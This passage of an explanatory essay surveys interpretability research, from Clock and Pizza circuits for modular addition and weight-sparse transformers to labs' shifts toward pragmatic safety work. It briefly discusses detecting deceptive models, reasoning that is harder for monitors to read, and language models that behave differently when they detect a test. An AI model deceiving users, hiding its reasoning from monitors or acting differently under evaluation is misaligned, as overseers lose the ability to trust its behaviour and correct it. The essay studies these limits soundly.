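The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. For 55 + 71, frequency 14 alone gives the right answer, 13, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 21 a score of 0.998. With all five weighted equally, 13 scores 5 and 21 scores only about 1.4, mainly because frequencies 35 and 52 give 21 negative scores.

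Removing any of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while removing all the others slightly improved it. By tracking the five frequencies during training, the team also found that the mechanism for adding had been forming for thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen sums jumped, which could not be seen from test accuracy alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely.

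Within months, however, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that slightly different networks use another procedure. They called the original procedure the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Clock network adds the angles of the two numbers, while a Pizza network takes the midpoint between their positions and computes the answer from the slice of the circle where it falls. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both midpoints are at the center even though the sums are 8 and 10. Pizza networks avoid this problem by using several circles. One network kept only 32.8% of its accuracy on a single circle but reached 91.4% on three.

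*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both procedures are versions of a more general one. Before that, they looked like evidence that two networks could learn the same narrow task from the same data in different ways. The general procedure resembles finding a number from its remainders. If a whole number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency similarly narrows down the possible answers, and together the frequencies leave only one.

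Later that year, much the same team went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that the supposed Clock network arranged its numbers in the same disc shape as the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. All these accounts include the circles and frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found, but they differ on how the network combines the two numbers to add them.

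### How complete the explanation is

Nanda and colleagues described what went into the network's middle layer and what came out, but not how the layer turned one into the other. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained this step for a Pizza network. They found that its 512 neurons approximate the area under a curve, each contributing one thin rectangle.

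They checked every input and measured the error of this approximation at 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. But when they used their explanation to prove a limit on the error without checking every input, the lowest limit they could prove was between 48% and 70%. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel out. Their proof shows that the explanation captures something real about the layer, but nobody in these studies has proved that an explanation of the whole network is complete.

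The work on modular addition also doesn't transfer automatically to similar tasks. Modular multiplication needed its own analysis, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) notes that an earlier study found that multiplication networks used all frequencies, rather than the small set that made addition networks interpretable.

Yip and colleagues found a new mechanism in models "the research community assumes that we understand quite well". The fraud analysts also felt more confident with explanations that didn't improve their decisions. The comparison is loose, because nobody measured the interpretability researchers' confidence, and their experiments did improve the account over time. But if specialists could be too sure about a network that only adds two numbers, a plausible explanation of a language model deserves more suspicion. Chatbot users are even less likely to notice a mistake, since the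 explanation they get may be fluent prose that no experiment has tested.

### Language models built to be readable

Rudin advised lenders to build readable models instead of explaining black boxes. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried something similar at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

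The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One model used a circuit with 12 parts and nine connections to close quoted text with the right mark. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a later part copied that record to the end of the text.

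Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The team predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting where a model will fail was the hardest of the four tests of understanding, and few of the credit studies attempted it.

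But the researchers chose the three circuits they studied in detail partly because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports a broader result: a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one by one, which isn't true of ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. The readable additive model for FICO's data lost almost no accuracy, but it started from meaningful features. A language model has to build its own concepts from raw text, and restricting it to few connections makes this inefficient.

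Training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their internal activity, partly avoids this problem. When the team changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test worked less well. The researchers suggest building such a sparse model for a limited but important range of behavior, such as deception, which would let them study a narrow question about a language model that stays general.

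### What interpretability teams now aim for

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for much faster progress in interpretability. Gülen (2025) reports in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* that Amodei set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027. That goal is less than a full explanation of a model, but detecting most problems reliably is still demanding, because people would need some way to know which problems they had missed.

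*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reply to the essay, disputes that such research is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Its author previously held the view it criticizes.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues say they now try to solve specific safety problems directly and measure their progress with experiments. Nanda, who led the original study of modular addition, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He was influenced partly by Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested.

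Anthropic's own team has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey says the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models' internal activity and investigating why they have misbehaved. Some of these tools already support monitors that Anthropic uses in production. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense, so Amodei's goal still looks distant with 2027 only weeks away.

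The credit evidence gives some support to these narrower aims. In the experiment by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, a regulator could check one property of a complex lending model without understanding the rest of the model. Similarly, a team that wants to know whether a language model is deceiving its users may not need to understand unrelated behavior, such as how the model closes brackets. But the regulator knew what to measure and had a target to compare it with. Deception is much harder to define, and researchers seldom have a large set of confirmed cases to test a detector on.

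### Where the comparison with credit breaks down

The difficulty of explaining credit models may make the prospects for understanding language models look worse than they are. Most of the tools lenders use only run a model on different inputs. Integrated Gradients uses the network's internal calculations, but it returns only a number for each input variable. Interpretability researchers try to identify the steps between input and output and change them, as Goel and colleagues did when they suppressed the pattern associated with refusal. Lenders could study their own neural networks this way, but they have little reason to do so for the letter to the applicant, which has to name factors and not mechanisms.

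Researchers can also question a language model in words, but not a boosted-tree credit model. Anthropic reports training language models to answer ordinary questions about their own internal activity. Their answers could suggest a cause nobody had thought to look for, whereas a Shapley calculation can only divide a score among features already listed.

Both advantages produce explanations that still need testing. A model's answer about itself is another output, and it may be wrong in the same way as the rationales Sharma's fraud agent gave for its errors. Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes it more important to examine models'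 internal activity directly.

Language models are also harder to test than credit models. A credit model gives the same record the same score whether an applicant or an examiner submits it, but a language model may respond differently if it detects signs in the text that it is being tested. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a language model will behave in use.
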